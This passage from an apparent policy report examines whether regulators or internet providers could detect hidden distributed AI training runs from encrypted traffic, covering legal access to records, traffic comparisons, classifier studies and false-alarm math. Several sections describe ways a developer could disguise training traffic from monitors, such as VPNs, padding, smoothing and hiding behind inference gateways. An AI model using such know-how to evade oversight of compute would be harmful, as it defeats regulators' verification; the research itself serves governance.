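An intelligence agency's access to traffic doesn't give a regulator the same access. Intelligence laws allow collection for national security and related purposes, usually by targeting foreigners, while the rules on training compute apply largely to domestic companies. For example, California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can't use Section 702 to check whether a developer in San Francisco has stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. A treaty would be different, because governments already use intelligence to check whether other countries comply with their commitments.

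The EU's Court of Justice allows governments to make providers run automated analysis on all their customers' traffic data only for national security. Mildebrath and González Vidal list the conditions. The analysis has to be limited in time and open to review, and the authority must publish general information about it. A person has to check every match. The criteria have to be set in advance, so a system that keeps learning from the traffic wouldn't qualify.

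A detector for AI training could perhaps meet those conditions. But the AI Act is mainly product regulation, and companies that break its rules on general-purpose models face fines, so searching every customer's traffic to enforce it would be very hard to justify unless a government could show that the hidden training itself threatened national security. Criminal law isn't an easy alternative, because most of the EU countries that Mildebrath and González Vidal compare reserve access to traffic data for serious crimes or crimes committed over a network.

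The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon loosen its position on data retention. In a case about a Belgian law against fraud and network misuse, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar argued in September 2026 that countries could require general retention for a wider range of purposes if providers kept the categories of data strictly apart. The court summarizes his opinion in *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Even if they agree with him, the retained data might not help find a training site. That requires combining addresses with times and volumes, and Szpunar's condition would prevent anyone from using the separate categories together for as long as providers keep the data.

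An American regulator might get flow records more easily, since it could try to buy them, as the tax authority did. US law generally stops internet providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but lets them share records other than content with private companies, which can then sell them. In a letter to the director of national intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) argued that such sales are probably unlawful across the industry. He reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission had held that selling sensitive location data requires informed consent, and that internet metadata can be just as sensitive.

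Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that commercial language models make purchased data a more powerful surveillance tool. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, demands that Congress make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys. More than 25 civil society groups went further in November 2026 and asked Congress to end such purchases as part of any deal on Section 702. If Congress agrees, a regulator would have to use legal process to get the data from providers, and would need to know which customers to ask about.

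## How does the traffic compare with video, backups and AI inference?

An internet provider can pick out a training site only if the site's traffic differs from that of other customers. A training site on a household line uses so much more data than a normal home that the provider can identify it from the monthly total alone. Its traffic may hardly stand out on a business line, because companies also make large, regular, encrypted transfers between their buildings.

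### Would a training site blend in with households?

Rahman compares a site's 40 Mb/s with the average American upload speed, which the testing company Ookla puts at 57 Mb/s. The Chinese average is 47 Mb/s. But households use only a tiny part of the speed they pay for. A site sending 40 Mb/s continuously would upload about 13 terabytes in a 30-day month.

OpenVault (2026), which measures usage for internet providers, found that the average American cable subscriber uploaded 58.2 gigabytes a month in the second quarter of 2026, and the average fiber subscriber 94.1. Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber* gives a newer OpenVault average of over 59.4 gigabytes a month, up from 48 a year earlier. Uploading 59.4 gigabytes a month averages 0.18 Mb/s, or 0.3% of the upload speed Ookla reports. If uploads kept growing at the same rate, the average subscriber would take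 25 years to reach 13 terabytes a month.

Here is how the training sites from earlier sections compare over a month:

| | Upload | Download | Upload relative to the average cable subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cable subscriber (measured) | 58 GB | 653 GB | 1 |
| Covenant-72B site (calculated) | 4 TB | 77 TB | 70 times |
| Site at 40 Mb/s in both directions (calculated) | 13 TB | 13 TB | 220 times |
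| INTELLECT-1 site (calculated) | 17 TB | 17 TB | 300 times |

Customers with faster lines don't upload proportionally more. OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 compared fiber and cable customers in the same broadband system. The fiber lines could upload at 677 Mb/s and the cable lines at 17.3 Mb/s, but the fiber customers uploaded only 66% more data.

Only 5.86% of cable subscribers use more than 2 terabytes a month, counting both directions, and only 0.23% use more than 5. All three training sites in the table would be in the group above 5 terabytes. A provider with a million typical customers would have about 2,300 in that group. A training site's uploads would probably stand out even among them, since most heavy users presumably download far more than they upload, though OpenVault doesn't publish uploads for this group separately. The group grew by 34% in a year, so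 a training site will be one of a larger number of heavy users in future.

The comparison probably understates how unusual a training site's traffic would be in a home. OpenVault's averages combine households and small businesses, according to POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026). OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 reports that homes download 23 times as much as they upload, compared with 7.3 times for other customers. At 23 to 1, a home that downloads 653 gigabytes uploads about 28.

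A Covenant-72B site downloads 19 times as much as it uploads, which would look quite normal for a home connection, so only the volume of its traffic would reveal it.

To stay within the average subscriber's monthly upload, a site training Covenant-72B could send only one update a day instead of 68. Staying below 5 terabytes a month is easier, but still limits a site to 7.7 Mb/s in each direction. In Rahman's simulation, a run above 10²⁵ FLOP cost billions of dollars even at 10 Mb/s per site. Splitting a site's 40 Mb/s over five lines from different providers would be cheaper than slowing the traffic, but each line would still upload more than 40 times the average subscriber's amount.

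Rahman's point that spare speed leaves room for disguise is a good argument against searching for regular bursts, but irregular timing doesn't lower the monthly total. The room is also limited. Even at full speed, a site that averages 40 Mb/s on a 57 Mb/s line has to send 70% of the time, so it can be silent for at most about seven hours a day. Training does fit on a household line, but the claim that it would pass for household use is wrong for any site near 40 Mb/s.

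### What else fills a home connection?

Video makes up 48% of what homes download, according to OpenVault's first-quarter figures. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) recorded YouTube streams, file downloads and AI services packet by packet. A video player downloads a burst of data to fill its buffer, stops downloading while the viewer watches, then downloads more. Between bursts, it sends only small messages back.

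Some training traffic would have a similar rhythm. In the earlier Streaming DiLoCo example, a site sent a piece of the model every 14 seconds, somewhat like a video player refilling its buffer. But the site would also upload as much as it downloaded, unlike a household streaming video. Even a site that mostly downloads would be hard to explain as video, because a household would need to stream 15 films in 4K at once, day and night, at a typical 16 Mb/s each, to match a Covenant-72B site.

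Video calls carry similar amounts of data in both directions, as does training traffic in a ring. But a high-definition call uses only about 3 Mb/s each way, or 1.35 gigabytes an hour, and is much shorter than a training run.

Security cameras have an upload schedule closer to that of training. A camera that sends 2 Mb/s to the cloud around the clock uploads 648 gigabytes a month, eleven times as much as the average subscriber uploads. Ten cameras at 4 Mb/s each would reach Rahman's 40 Mb/s. However, cameras download almost nothing, while every training site has to receive updates as well as send them.

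A cloud backup is also almost entirely upload traffic. The first backup of a computer with a terabyte of files takes 39 hours at 57 Mb/s, and its volume during that time could easily be mistaken for training. After that, the program uploads only files that have changed. A provider that waited a week could tell the two apart, since large training runs last weeks or months.

File sharing is the hardest household traffic to distinguish from training. A BitTorrent program exchanges pieces of files with dozens of strangers, uploads as well as downloads, and can run continuously for months. Without a VPN, its large and constantly changing set of partners distinguishes it from training that uses a ring or a storage relay, though less clearly from peer-to-peer training. But many people run BitTorrent through a VPN. Their internet provider then sees heavy traffic in both directions at all hours, with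 one partner and no fixed period. A site that trained through a VPN and spread out its exchanges would look much the same. This is an inference from how the programs work, and testing it would require traffic recordings of both.

### Why business lines are harder

The developer in Rahman's scenario has little reason to use a household line. Sixteen H100 chips can draw 11 kilowatts, about nine times what an average American home uses, and Rahman points out that a faster connection costs almost nothing compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware. On a 1 Gb/s business line, 40 Mb/s is 4% of the capacity.

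Many companies keep a second copy of their data in another building in case the first copy is lost. Keeping the second copy up to date is called replication. Some systems send every change as it happens, which produces a nearly continuous flow. Others collect changes and send them on a schedule, such as every 15 minutes or every hour, which produces regular bursts. Both kinds of traffic usually run day and night through an encrypted tunnel between two fixed addresses.

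The volumes are similar too. Suppose a company stores 10 terabytes and changes 2% of it each day. It would send 200 gigabytes a day to its second site, more than the 135 gigabytes that a Covenant-72B site uploaded. If it changed 4.3% a day, it would average 40 Mb/s. These figures are hypothetical, but such a company wouldn't be unusual. In OpenVault's broad averages, cloud connections account for 20% of uploads on non-residential lines, which is consistent with these examples.

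Ordinary traffic can also share the less obvious features of training. Two offices that back up to each other have balanced traffic, as neighbors in a training ring do. If 20 branches keep a shared folder in cloud storage, each uploads its own changes and downloads everyone else's, so it can download 19 times as much as it uploads. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates the same way, so a provider couldn't tell from that ratio alone whether it was seeing file sharing or training.

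The best remaining clue is probably the size of each transfer. Replication sends whatever has changed, so an office normally sends more on a Monday afternoon than on a Sunday night. Covenant-72B's updates were the same size at every hour of the week, and even sampled flow records are accurate enough to show this. But the clue weakens if other traffic shares the tunnel, and a developer could remove it by adding random amounts of meaningless data. Replication on a fixed schedule is therefore the hardest traffic to distinguish from training on an ordinary business line.

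A storage company has a different problem, because some of its innocent customers also run AI chips. The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reported that traffic to and from "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) varied widely in early 2026, while traffic with internet providers kept its usual pattern. Customers who load training text or save checkpoints move very large files in bursts. To recognize a training run, Backblaze would have to notice that a group of accounts kept reading one another's files.

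### One person using an AI model

AI inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a moment to compute. Most services send tokens as the model produces them so the user can start reading. The answer therefore crosses the network as a long series of small messages instead of one file.

Encryption hides the words in these messages but adds only a fixed amount to their length. If the wrapping around each token takes 200 bytes, a six-letter token makes a 206-byte message and a three-letter token makes a 203-byte one. An observer can therefore work out the length of each token and measure the pauses between them.

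In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timings alone, and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

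For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are right. McDonald and Bar Or also projected that with 10,000 other conversations for every target, a classifier could still find a fifth of the targets with no false alarms, again for 17 of the models. That projection is shaky because they had fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations per model, which isn't enough to measure such a low rate of false alarms.

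Defenses helped only partly. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each message, which lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several tokens together worked well for most models, but much less well for GPT-4o mini. Injecting fake packets also reduced the scores, but required two to three times as much traffic.

Other researchers have extended the idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks by repeatedly calling a model and other software. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) uses timing, packet counts and uploads as well as packet sizes, because the big providers already group and pad their tokens. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studies whether an observer can identify the task several agents are working on together.

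Training traffic doesn't necessarily leak as much as inference traffic. Whisper Leak's methods work because each small packet reflects something that the model wrote. A training update goes out as gigabytes of full packets, and its size is normally the same whatever the values are. The methods are better suited to recognizing inference so that an observer can exclude it. A flow record might even be enough for that, because dividing its bytes by its packets gives the average packet size, which is close to 1,500 bytes for an update and probably a few hundred for a streamed answer.

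One person's AI use also generates far too little traffic to be confused with training. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, analyzed measurements made for 3GPP, the body that sets mobile network standards. A personal assistant agent sent about 176 kilobytes and received about 354 kilobytes per request. A user would have to make nine requests a second, continuously, to upload as much as a Covenant-72B site.

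OpenVault's household figures support the same conclusion. Its "cloud sync" category, which includes ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, makes up 15 to 16% of the uploads it could classify. If that share holds for all of the average subscriber's uploads, the category accounts for about 9 gigabytes a month, less than five Covenant-72B updates.

The direction of the traffic doesn't help identify inference. In the measurements Bouazizi analyzed, generating an image involved downloading 13,000 times as much data as was uploaded, while asking questions about a video involved uploading about 300 times as much as was downloaded. Timing varies almost as much. Nguyen and colleagues found that streamed text usually arrived in bursts about 10 milliseconds apart, while partly finished images arrived at intervals similar to a video player's. A 15-minute session with a coding agent included bulk file transfers,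 regular back-and-forth exchanges and stretches with no clear pattern.

### A site that serves many users

When a site runs a model for the public, its connection carries all its users' conversations at once, so the volume can match that of training. If each request moved as much data as Bouazizi's assistant agent, and all of it passed through one site, that site would send 40 Mb/s at 14 requests a second. An image service could reach that rate by sending about three 1.5-megabyte pictures a second.

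Training and inference traffic differ mostly in who is at the other end. Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues (2025), in *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic*, an expired proposal to the internet's standards body, describe training traffic as a few large transfers that start together and then stop. They note that inference inherently involves the internet because that is where the users are. A serving site would have short connections with thousands of home, office and mobile addresses, and its traffic would rise and fall with its users' daily activity. A training site exchanges data with only a few partners, and its activity doesn't depend on the time of day.

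Many services put a gateway company between their servers and the public, so the site's own provider sees only one partner, as it would with a storage relay. The daily cycle may also disappear if the site fills its quiet hours with bulk jobs, such as summarizing a company's archive. The direction of traffic still helps distinguish inference from training in some cases, because a site that generates text or images usually sends more than it receives, while a site training in a ring sends and receives about the same amount.

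Reinforcement learning removes most of these differences, because the machines that generate answers for training are doing inference. The main clue is how often they download new model weights. An ordinary serving site might do so every few weeks, while a machine in a run like INTELLECT-2 does so continually. Compression would make those downloads less conspicuous.

In a building already known to contain AI chips, inference behind a gateway is probably the best disguise for training, because it gives the owner an obvious reason for the hardware, the electricity and the constant encrypted traffic. Some chips could both train and run inference, as in Twelftree and colleagues' experiments, and the users' requests would then hide part of the training traffic.

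### Feature by feature

The training figures in this table are calculated from each run's settings. The video volume combines OpenVault's measurements, and the figure for one AI user is for 100 requests at Bouazizi's measured averages. The other volumes are examples based on typical speeds. Most entries on timing, partners and hours are based on how each service works.

| Traffic | Direction | Volume per day | Length of bursts | Regularity | Partners | Hours |
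|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 site | Equal | 580 GB each way | About 8 minutes | Every 46 minutes, with some drift | Two, or VPN relays | All |
| Covenant-72B site | 19 to 1 down | 135 GB up, 2.6 TB down | 70 seconds, possibly much longer | Every 21 minutes, possibly 32 | One storage company | All |
| Video streaming | Almost all down | 10 GB for an average subscriber | Seconds | Repeats while playing | A few | Mostly evenings |
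| Video call | About equal | 1.35 GB each way per hour | Continuous | Steady during the call | One or a few | Mostly daytime |
| Security camera, always on | Almost all up | 22 GB | Continuous | Steady | One | All |
| Cloud backup | Almost all up | Up to 616 GB at 57 Mb/s, then little | Up to days at first, then minutes | Often nightly | One | Often at night |
| File sharing | Both ways | Anything up to the line's limit | Hours | None | Dozens, or one VPN | Often all |
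| Business replication | Mostly one way | 200 GB for a company with 10 TB | Minutes, or continuous | Often on a schedule | One or two | All, busiest in office hours |
| One AI user | Depends on the task | 18 MB up, 35 MB down | Milliseconds to seconds | Irregular | A few | Waking hours |
| AI serving site | More up than down for text and images | 432 GB up at 14 requests a second | Continuous when busy | Daily cycle | Thousands, or one gateway | All, quieter at night |

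## Can a classifier recognize encrypted training traffic?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a classifier on the encrypted traffic of a low-communication training run between distant sites. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found none. The first was for ways to identify federated learning, a related kind of training, from its traffic. The second was for papers since June 2025 on internet providers monitoring DiLoCo and decentralized training. The third was for papers since December 2025 on low-communication training in connection with encrypted traffic and treaty verification. These searches would miss work published only outside arXiv, and an intelligence agency that had built such a classifier would probably keep it secret.

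In Rahman's judgment, which is not based on an experiment, monitoring by internet providers would have "very low" effectiveness against both governments and private developers. This is the worst rating of six countermeasures, and Rahman recommends against it. The main reasons are that the traffic is encrypted, that a site needs little bandwidth, and that the traffic could therefore be disguised. Even if a regulator found a site, Rahman adds, it might not be able to prove that the site was part of a larger run. Rahman calls for more research into whether any detection method is feasible.

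*Beyond Training* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the bandwidth profile of a low-communication site as "indistinguishable from non-AI workloads". This is also only an assertion. It is too strong for home connections, because households upload so little, but it may be right for business lines.

### How a traffic classifier works

Researchers start with recordings of connections whose purpose they know. They turn each recording into a list of numbers, called features, and train a classifier to predict the purpose from them. Then they test it on recordings they held back. A common choice of classifier is a random forest, which builds many small decision trees from random parts of the data and takes the majority answer.

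A classifier can use traffic statistics or raw bytes as its features. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* uses 176 statistics, covering packet sizes, directions, pauses and bursts, to identify which of ten language models produced an encrypted answer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites that paper's result as 97.7% balanced accuracy, the success rate averaged over the models. Raw-byte classifiers feed whole packets, including headers, into a neural network built much like a language model.

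Flow records don't contain raw packets, so a classifier for training sites would probably use statistics. Useful ones might include daily upload volume, the ratio of download to upload, the height of the autocorrelation peak, and how much large transfers vary in size.

Three scores come up repeatedly. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real training sites that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged sites that are real training sites. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when precision and recall are both high.

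### Training jobs inside a data center

The best results on real language-model training come from a cloud platform that wanted to diagnose slow jobs. Its customers don't disclose how they set up their training, so Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, worked it out from flow records copied at the network switches:

1. If any data passes between two GPUs, the program puts them in the same group.
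2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch.
3. For each pair of GPUs, it uses the pauses between flows to find where one training step ends and the next begins.
4. It counts the different flow sizes within a step. Pipeline traffic usually has one size, while gradient exchanges have several.

From one minute of records, the program found 19 jobs across 2,880 GPUs, and information from the customers confirmed them. In five other jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly labeled every communicating pair as exchanging either pipeline data or gradients. Its final step corrects labels using the fact that if GPU A shares gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same group. Without that step, accuracy was 96%.

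These results show that training has a strong enough rhythm for software to reconstruct it without reading any content. But Jiang and colleagues already knew the machines were training, so they didn't have to distinguish training from other activity. They also had complete records and a map of which GPU was in which server.

The grouping step would fail on the public internet. It works in a data center because unrelated jobs don't contact each other, but most internet customers contact the same few large companies, so grouping them this way would put nearly everyone in one group. The method would also need much more time. Twelve 5-second steps would take one minute, while 12 of INTELLECT-1's worldwide rounds took about nine hours.

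### Federated learning

In federated learning, devices such as phones or hospital computers train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, which averages them. DiLoCo is a variant of this procedure, so its traffic follows a similar pattern of a download, a quiet period while the device trains, and an upload.

*Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell from network traffic what kind of model devices were training. It compared convolutional networks, which usually process images, with recurrent networks, which process sequences. Programs on a single computer stood in for the devices. A random forest trained on 16 traffic recordings classified all 23 test recordings correctly, and two other methods got 22 right.

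That is a very small test. A classifier with a true error rate of 12% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting 23 out of 23. Shuvo and Hossain say the limited data probably led to overfitting, meaning the classifier learned quirks of those recordings.

In a follow-up with real devices, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) connected two laptops and a small Nvidia computer to a server over Wi-Fi and recorded the encrypted traffic at the access point. It split the traffic into windows of about five minutes and classified them by combining two random forests, one using summary statistics and one using details of individual packets. With only model types from its training data, the classifier's F1 score was 0.99 for convolutional networks and 0.98 for recurrent ones. With unfamiliar types mixed in, the scores fell to about 0.91 and 0.88.

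On unfamiliar models, the classifier reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.93 using only summary statistics, and between 0.51 and 0.72 using only packet details. This is mildly encouraging for detecting training between distant sites, because summaries are closer to what network operators keep. Scores improved as the window lengthened to about four minutes, held steady until seven, and then declined as windows included several rounds and the idle time between them. A detector for low-communication training would need windows of many hours, and might need several lengths, since an outsider doesn't know how long a round lasts.

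Neither study shows whether a regulator could distinguish training from other kinds of traffic, because all the recordings came from federated learning. Shuvo and colleagues designed their classifier to reject unrelated traffic, but the unfamiliar examples in their test came from training other models, not from video or backups. Some of the success probably also comes from differences in update size. An update takes 4 bytes per weight in their setup, so an update for an image model with 12 million weights is 48 megabytes, and one for a small recurrent network is far smaller. An observer of language-model training could estimate the size of an update in the same way, but many other transfers are just as big.

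### Cryptocurrency mining

Studies of cryptocurrency mining compare hidden computing with ordinary traffic. Like a training site, a mining computer runs for long periods and regularly contacts the same partner, in this case a "pool" that hands out work. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted mining traffic for seven currencies and mixed it with a roughly equal amount of ordinary traffic from 25 users. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.99.

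When Shi and colleagues' classifier flags a connection, a second program contacts the suspected mining pool and sends the opening message a miner would send. A real pool replies in a recognizable way. They report that this check cut false positives from an industry average of around 30% to below 5%.

The first stage might work for training traffic, but the second probably wouldn't. Mining pools use a few public protocols and accept connections from strangers, while the operators of a private training run have no reason to. Investigators would have to confirm a suspicion more slowly, such as by asking the customer or visiting the building. Mining also produces very little traffic, so its detectors depend on the timing of small messages, which packet sampling destroys.

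Cryptomining researchers also have better data. *CESNET-MINER22* (2022) contains about 2 million flow records from a Czech national network for designing a detector and another 1.1 million for evaluating it. There is no similar public dataset for low-communication training.

### Why laboratory scores fall in use

A classifier can score well by learning differences between the recordings that are unrelated to the activity it is meant to recognize. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) examined how often this happens in research on encrypted traffic, focusing on classifiers that use raw bytes.

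In four widely used datasets from before 2018, 69.7% to 98.9% of the recorded sessions were unencrypted, so classifiers trained on them could use content that a modern network would hide. Wickramasinghe and colleagues therefore built a new dataset of 120,000 sessions with 40 websites, all encrypted to the current standard.

They then ran 348 experiments on two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC. In each one, they hid some of the information, retrained the classifier, and measured its accuracy at sorting traffic into ten classes, where guessing would score 0.10. These are averages over different ways of preparing the data, and the last two rows cover fewer of those ways:

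| What the classifier received | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Everything except addresses and ports | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Only the encrypted content | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Identical filler bytes of the same length | 0.12 | 0.39 |

Much of the original accuracy came from recognizing addresses and ports. A classifier that identifies a website by its address will fail when the address changes, because it hasn't learned what the website's traffic looks like. In the last two rows, YaTC did better when meaningless filler replaced the encrypted content, which shows that the content was useless apart from its length.

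Some leaks are harder to notice. Each connection numbers its bytes from a random starting point, so packets from the same connection have similar numbers. If some of those packets are in the training set and others are in the test set, the classifier can match them by number. Wickramasinghe and colleagues prepared the data as the classifiers' developers had, then scrambled every field that leaked identity, session or time. ET-BERT's score fell from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68. Scrambling simulates new conditions by removing clues that wouldn't carry over to them, but the researchers didn't test the classifiers on a new live network, where other things would change too.

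Newer work reports similar drops. In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025), Lin, Meng and colleagues found that the F1 of another classifier, Pcap-Encoder, fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when they blanked out the address fields. *ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments in which controlling for such leaks lowered the performance of representative classifiers by more than 20 percentage points.

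Better general classifiers won't necessarily help recognize training traffic. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ET-BERT and a newer model, TrafficFormer, reached an F1 of about 0.83 on traffic from medical devices, even with addresses removed and using only the first five packets of each connection. But the first five packets of an upload to cloud storage mostly set up the connection, so they would look much the same whether the file was a model update or a backup.

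The exact drops don't apply to a detector based on volumes and timing, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues excluded such detectors. But researchers could easily make the same mistake with one, because there have been few large public runs and all the sites in a run share its software, schedule and update size. If they trained a detector on 13 of INTELLECT-1's sites and tested it on the 14th, a perfect score would show only that it could recognize INTELLECT-1. A fair test would hold back entire runs for testing, preferably ones that used a different training method.

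### 625 sites among 100 million lines

Even a classifier that keeps its laboratory score can be useless if what it looks for is rare. In Rahman's simulation, a developer needs 625 small sites to match the computing used to train Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at a hardware cost of $441 million. Suppose those sites are hidden among 100 million internet lines, and a classifier detects 95% of them. The base rate, *b*, is 625 in 100 million, or 0.000625%. With a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*:

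*precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))*

The classifier finds 594 of the sites. If it flags 0.1% of innocent lines, it raises about 100,000 false alarms, and only 0.6% of its alarms are correct. If it flags one innocent line in a million, it raises about 100 false alarms, and 86% of its alarms are correct.

On a test set split evenly between training and other traffic, the classifier with the 0.1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 0.97. Those scores would look excellent in a paper, but in use more than 99% of the classifier's alarms would be false. An F1 of 0.99 on balanced data, like the one for cryptomining, is compatible with a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean a million false alarms here.

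How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) compares the inspections needed in a search based on electricity use with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year. At that pace, checking 100,000 false alarms would take more than three years. A monitor at a known site can tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate because it has few places to check, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports its main result at a rate of 1%.

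### Filtering by volume first

A provider could first rule out customers who upload too little to be training, then run the classifier only on the rest. There are no published figures for how many lines upload several terabytes a month, but OpenVault's figure for total use is a rough substitute. It shows that 0.23% of cable subscribers use more than 5 terabytes a month, uploads and downloads combined. That would leave 230,000 of 100 million lines. If all 625 sites are in that group, the base rate rises from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 368.

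| False-positive rate | False alarms, all lines | Precision | False alarms, heavy users only | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 2,294 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.6% | 229 | 72% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 5.6% | 23 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 86% | Probably none | Over 99% |

An upload filter should reduce false alarms further, because many heavy users mostly download. If only a tenth of the 230,000 lines uploaded enough to pass the filter, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 23 false alarms.

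This calculation assumes that the classifier wrongly flags heavy users no more often than other customers, which is unlikely. The filter removes the lines that were easiest to rule out and keeps the file sharers, camera systems and offices with large backups. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 100,000 lines, and half of them belong to heavy users. The filter then leaves 50,000 false alarms, and precision rises only from 0.6% to 1.2%. Precision after filtering therefore depends on the false-positive rate among heavy users, which nobody has measured.

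OpenVault's figures also come mostly from homes. A larger share of customers would pass the filter on business lines, which suit such a developer better.

Checking each line twice has a similar problem, because the second check would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. An office that copies its data to another building every 20 minutes this week will do the same next week. Two checks with a false-positive rate of 0.1% each would both flag only one innocent line in a million, but only if their errors were independent. A second check helps more if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as matching traffic at another suspected site.

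### What would an informative trial look like?

*OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (Xue, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for testing a classifier of training traffic. The researchers point out that earlier studies had tested VPN classifiers on balanced datasets, although VPN traffic is rare in practice. They tried their own detector on a live regional network in the United States serving a million people, where it examined about 2 billion flows a day for eight days.

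To measure the detection rate, the researchers created 2,000 VPN connections inside the network, and the detector found 1,718 of them. To estimate false positives, they investigated the 3,638 flows it flagged in the network's traffic and found evidence that 3,245 were VPN connections. Even if the other 393 were all mistakes, the detector would have wrongly flagged only about one in 40 million flows.

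Training traffic probably can't match that result. OpenVPN connections begin with a distinctive exchange of messages, and Xue and colleagues could contact each suspected server to confirm what it was. A training site can use the same encryption and storage services as everyone else. The design of the trial would still work:

- **Planted sites.** Researchers would run real low-communication training on ordinary home and business lines, using several methods and several ways of exchanging updates. They would develop the detector on some runs and test it on others.
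- **Real background traffic.** A provider would supply the records it normally keeps, with its usual sampling, for several weeks. These would have to include many customers with large backups, shared storage or AI services.
- **A fixed threshold.** The researchers would decide what counts as an alarm before seeing the test data, and would report false positives separately for heavy users.

The trial would need to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* innocent lines, the researchers can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes 3 million innocent lines, more than the network in the VPN study had. Showing a rate below 0.1% among heavy users takes only 3,000 innocent lines from that group. If heavy users make up 0.23% of subscribers, as in OpenVault's data, a provider with 1.3 million subscribers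 would have about that many.

Privacy would be harder to protect than in the VPN study, because a training detector has to track the volume and timing of each customer's traffic for days or weeks. In the VPN study, Xue and colleagues saved the addresses and ports of suspected servers but no customer addresses. Someone also has to find out what the flagged customers were doing, since an unexpected alarm could be a mistake or an actual training run.

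A much easier first step would be for volunteers in the next open training run to record their own connections. The recordings would replace the calculated traffic patterns with real ones and give other researchers data to test a detector on, though researchers couldn't use them to measure false positives.

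## Can training sites be found by linking their traffic?

An observer who can't recognize one training site might still recognize a group of them. A single site can look just like a company that copies its data to another building every 20 minutes. But sites in a Covenant-72B-style run work in the same rounds, so they upload files of the same size at about the same time, 68 times a day, for weeks. It would be very strange for 20 unrelated customers to do this.

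Synchronizing at random times hides the period of a single site's traffic but doesn't stop an observer from linking sites. All the sites must still synchronize at the same times, so their traffic patterns match each other and almost nothing else. Smoothing works better, because sites that send at a constant rate have no bursts to match.

Graph methods look for unusual groups in records of which computers contact which. Flow correlation compares the timing and volume of traffic at two places. Researchers have tested both on other kinds of traffic, mainly from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and the anonymity network Tor, so everything below about training sites is inference.

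### Unusual groups in who contacts whom

In a communication graph, each internet address is a point, and a line joins any two addresses that exchanged data. Nagaraja, Mittal and colleagues (2010), in *BotGrep*, used such a graph to find peer-to-peer botnets, whose members pass orders to one another. Their method relies on random walks, which start at one address and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen contact. Within a peer-to-peer botnet, a few steps can lead almost anywhere, while walks through ordinary traffic spread out more slowly. The program works like this:

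1. It starts short walks from every address and calculates how likely they are to end at each one, adjusted for the address's number of contacts. It then groups addresses with similar values.
2. Within each group, it runs more walks and removes addresses with weak connections to the rest.
3. It checks that the remaining group has no bottlenecks, that walks spread evenly through it, and that its members have similar numbers of contacts. If the group fails, the program divides it again.

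Nagaraja and colleagues added artificial botnets to graphs of real internet traffic and used a program to find them. In one example with 104,426 points, the program's first step narrowed the search to 17,576. Its final list had 10,143, of which 9,905 belonged to the 10,000-member botnet. Across the main tests, it found 93 to 99% of members and wrongly flagged less than 0.6% of other addresses. Sampled records may be enough for this method, because a simulation that recorded one packet in 500 captured every link in a real botnet's traffic within 50 minutes.

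The smallest botnet in these tests had 100 members, five times as many as Covenant-72B had contributing sites. BotGrep's success would also depend on the shape of the training network, and a fully connected peer-to-peer run would suit it best. A ring has a bottleneck because only two links join its halves. In a star-shaped network, the central server has far more contacts than the sites around it, and Nagaraja and colleagues included the third check specifically to reject such networks. An investigator would need different rules for rings and stars, such as looking for closed loops of links that all carry the same volume.

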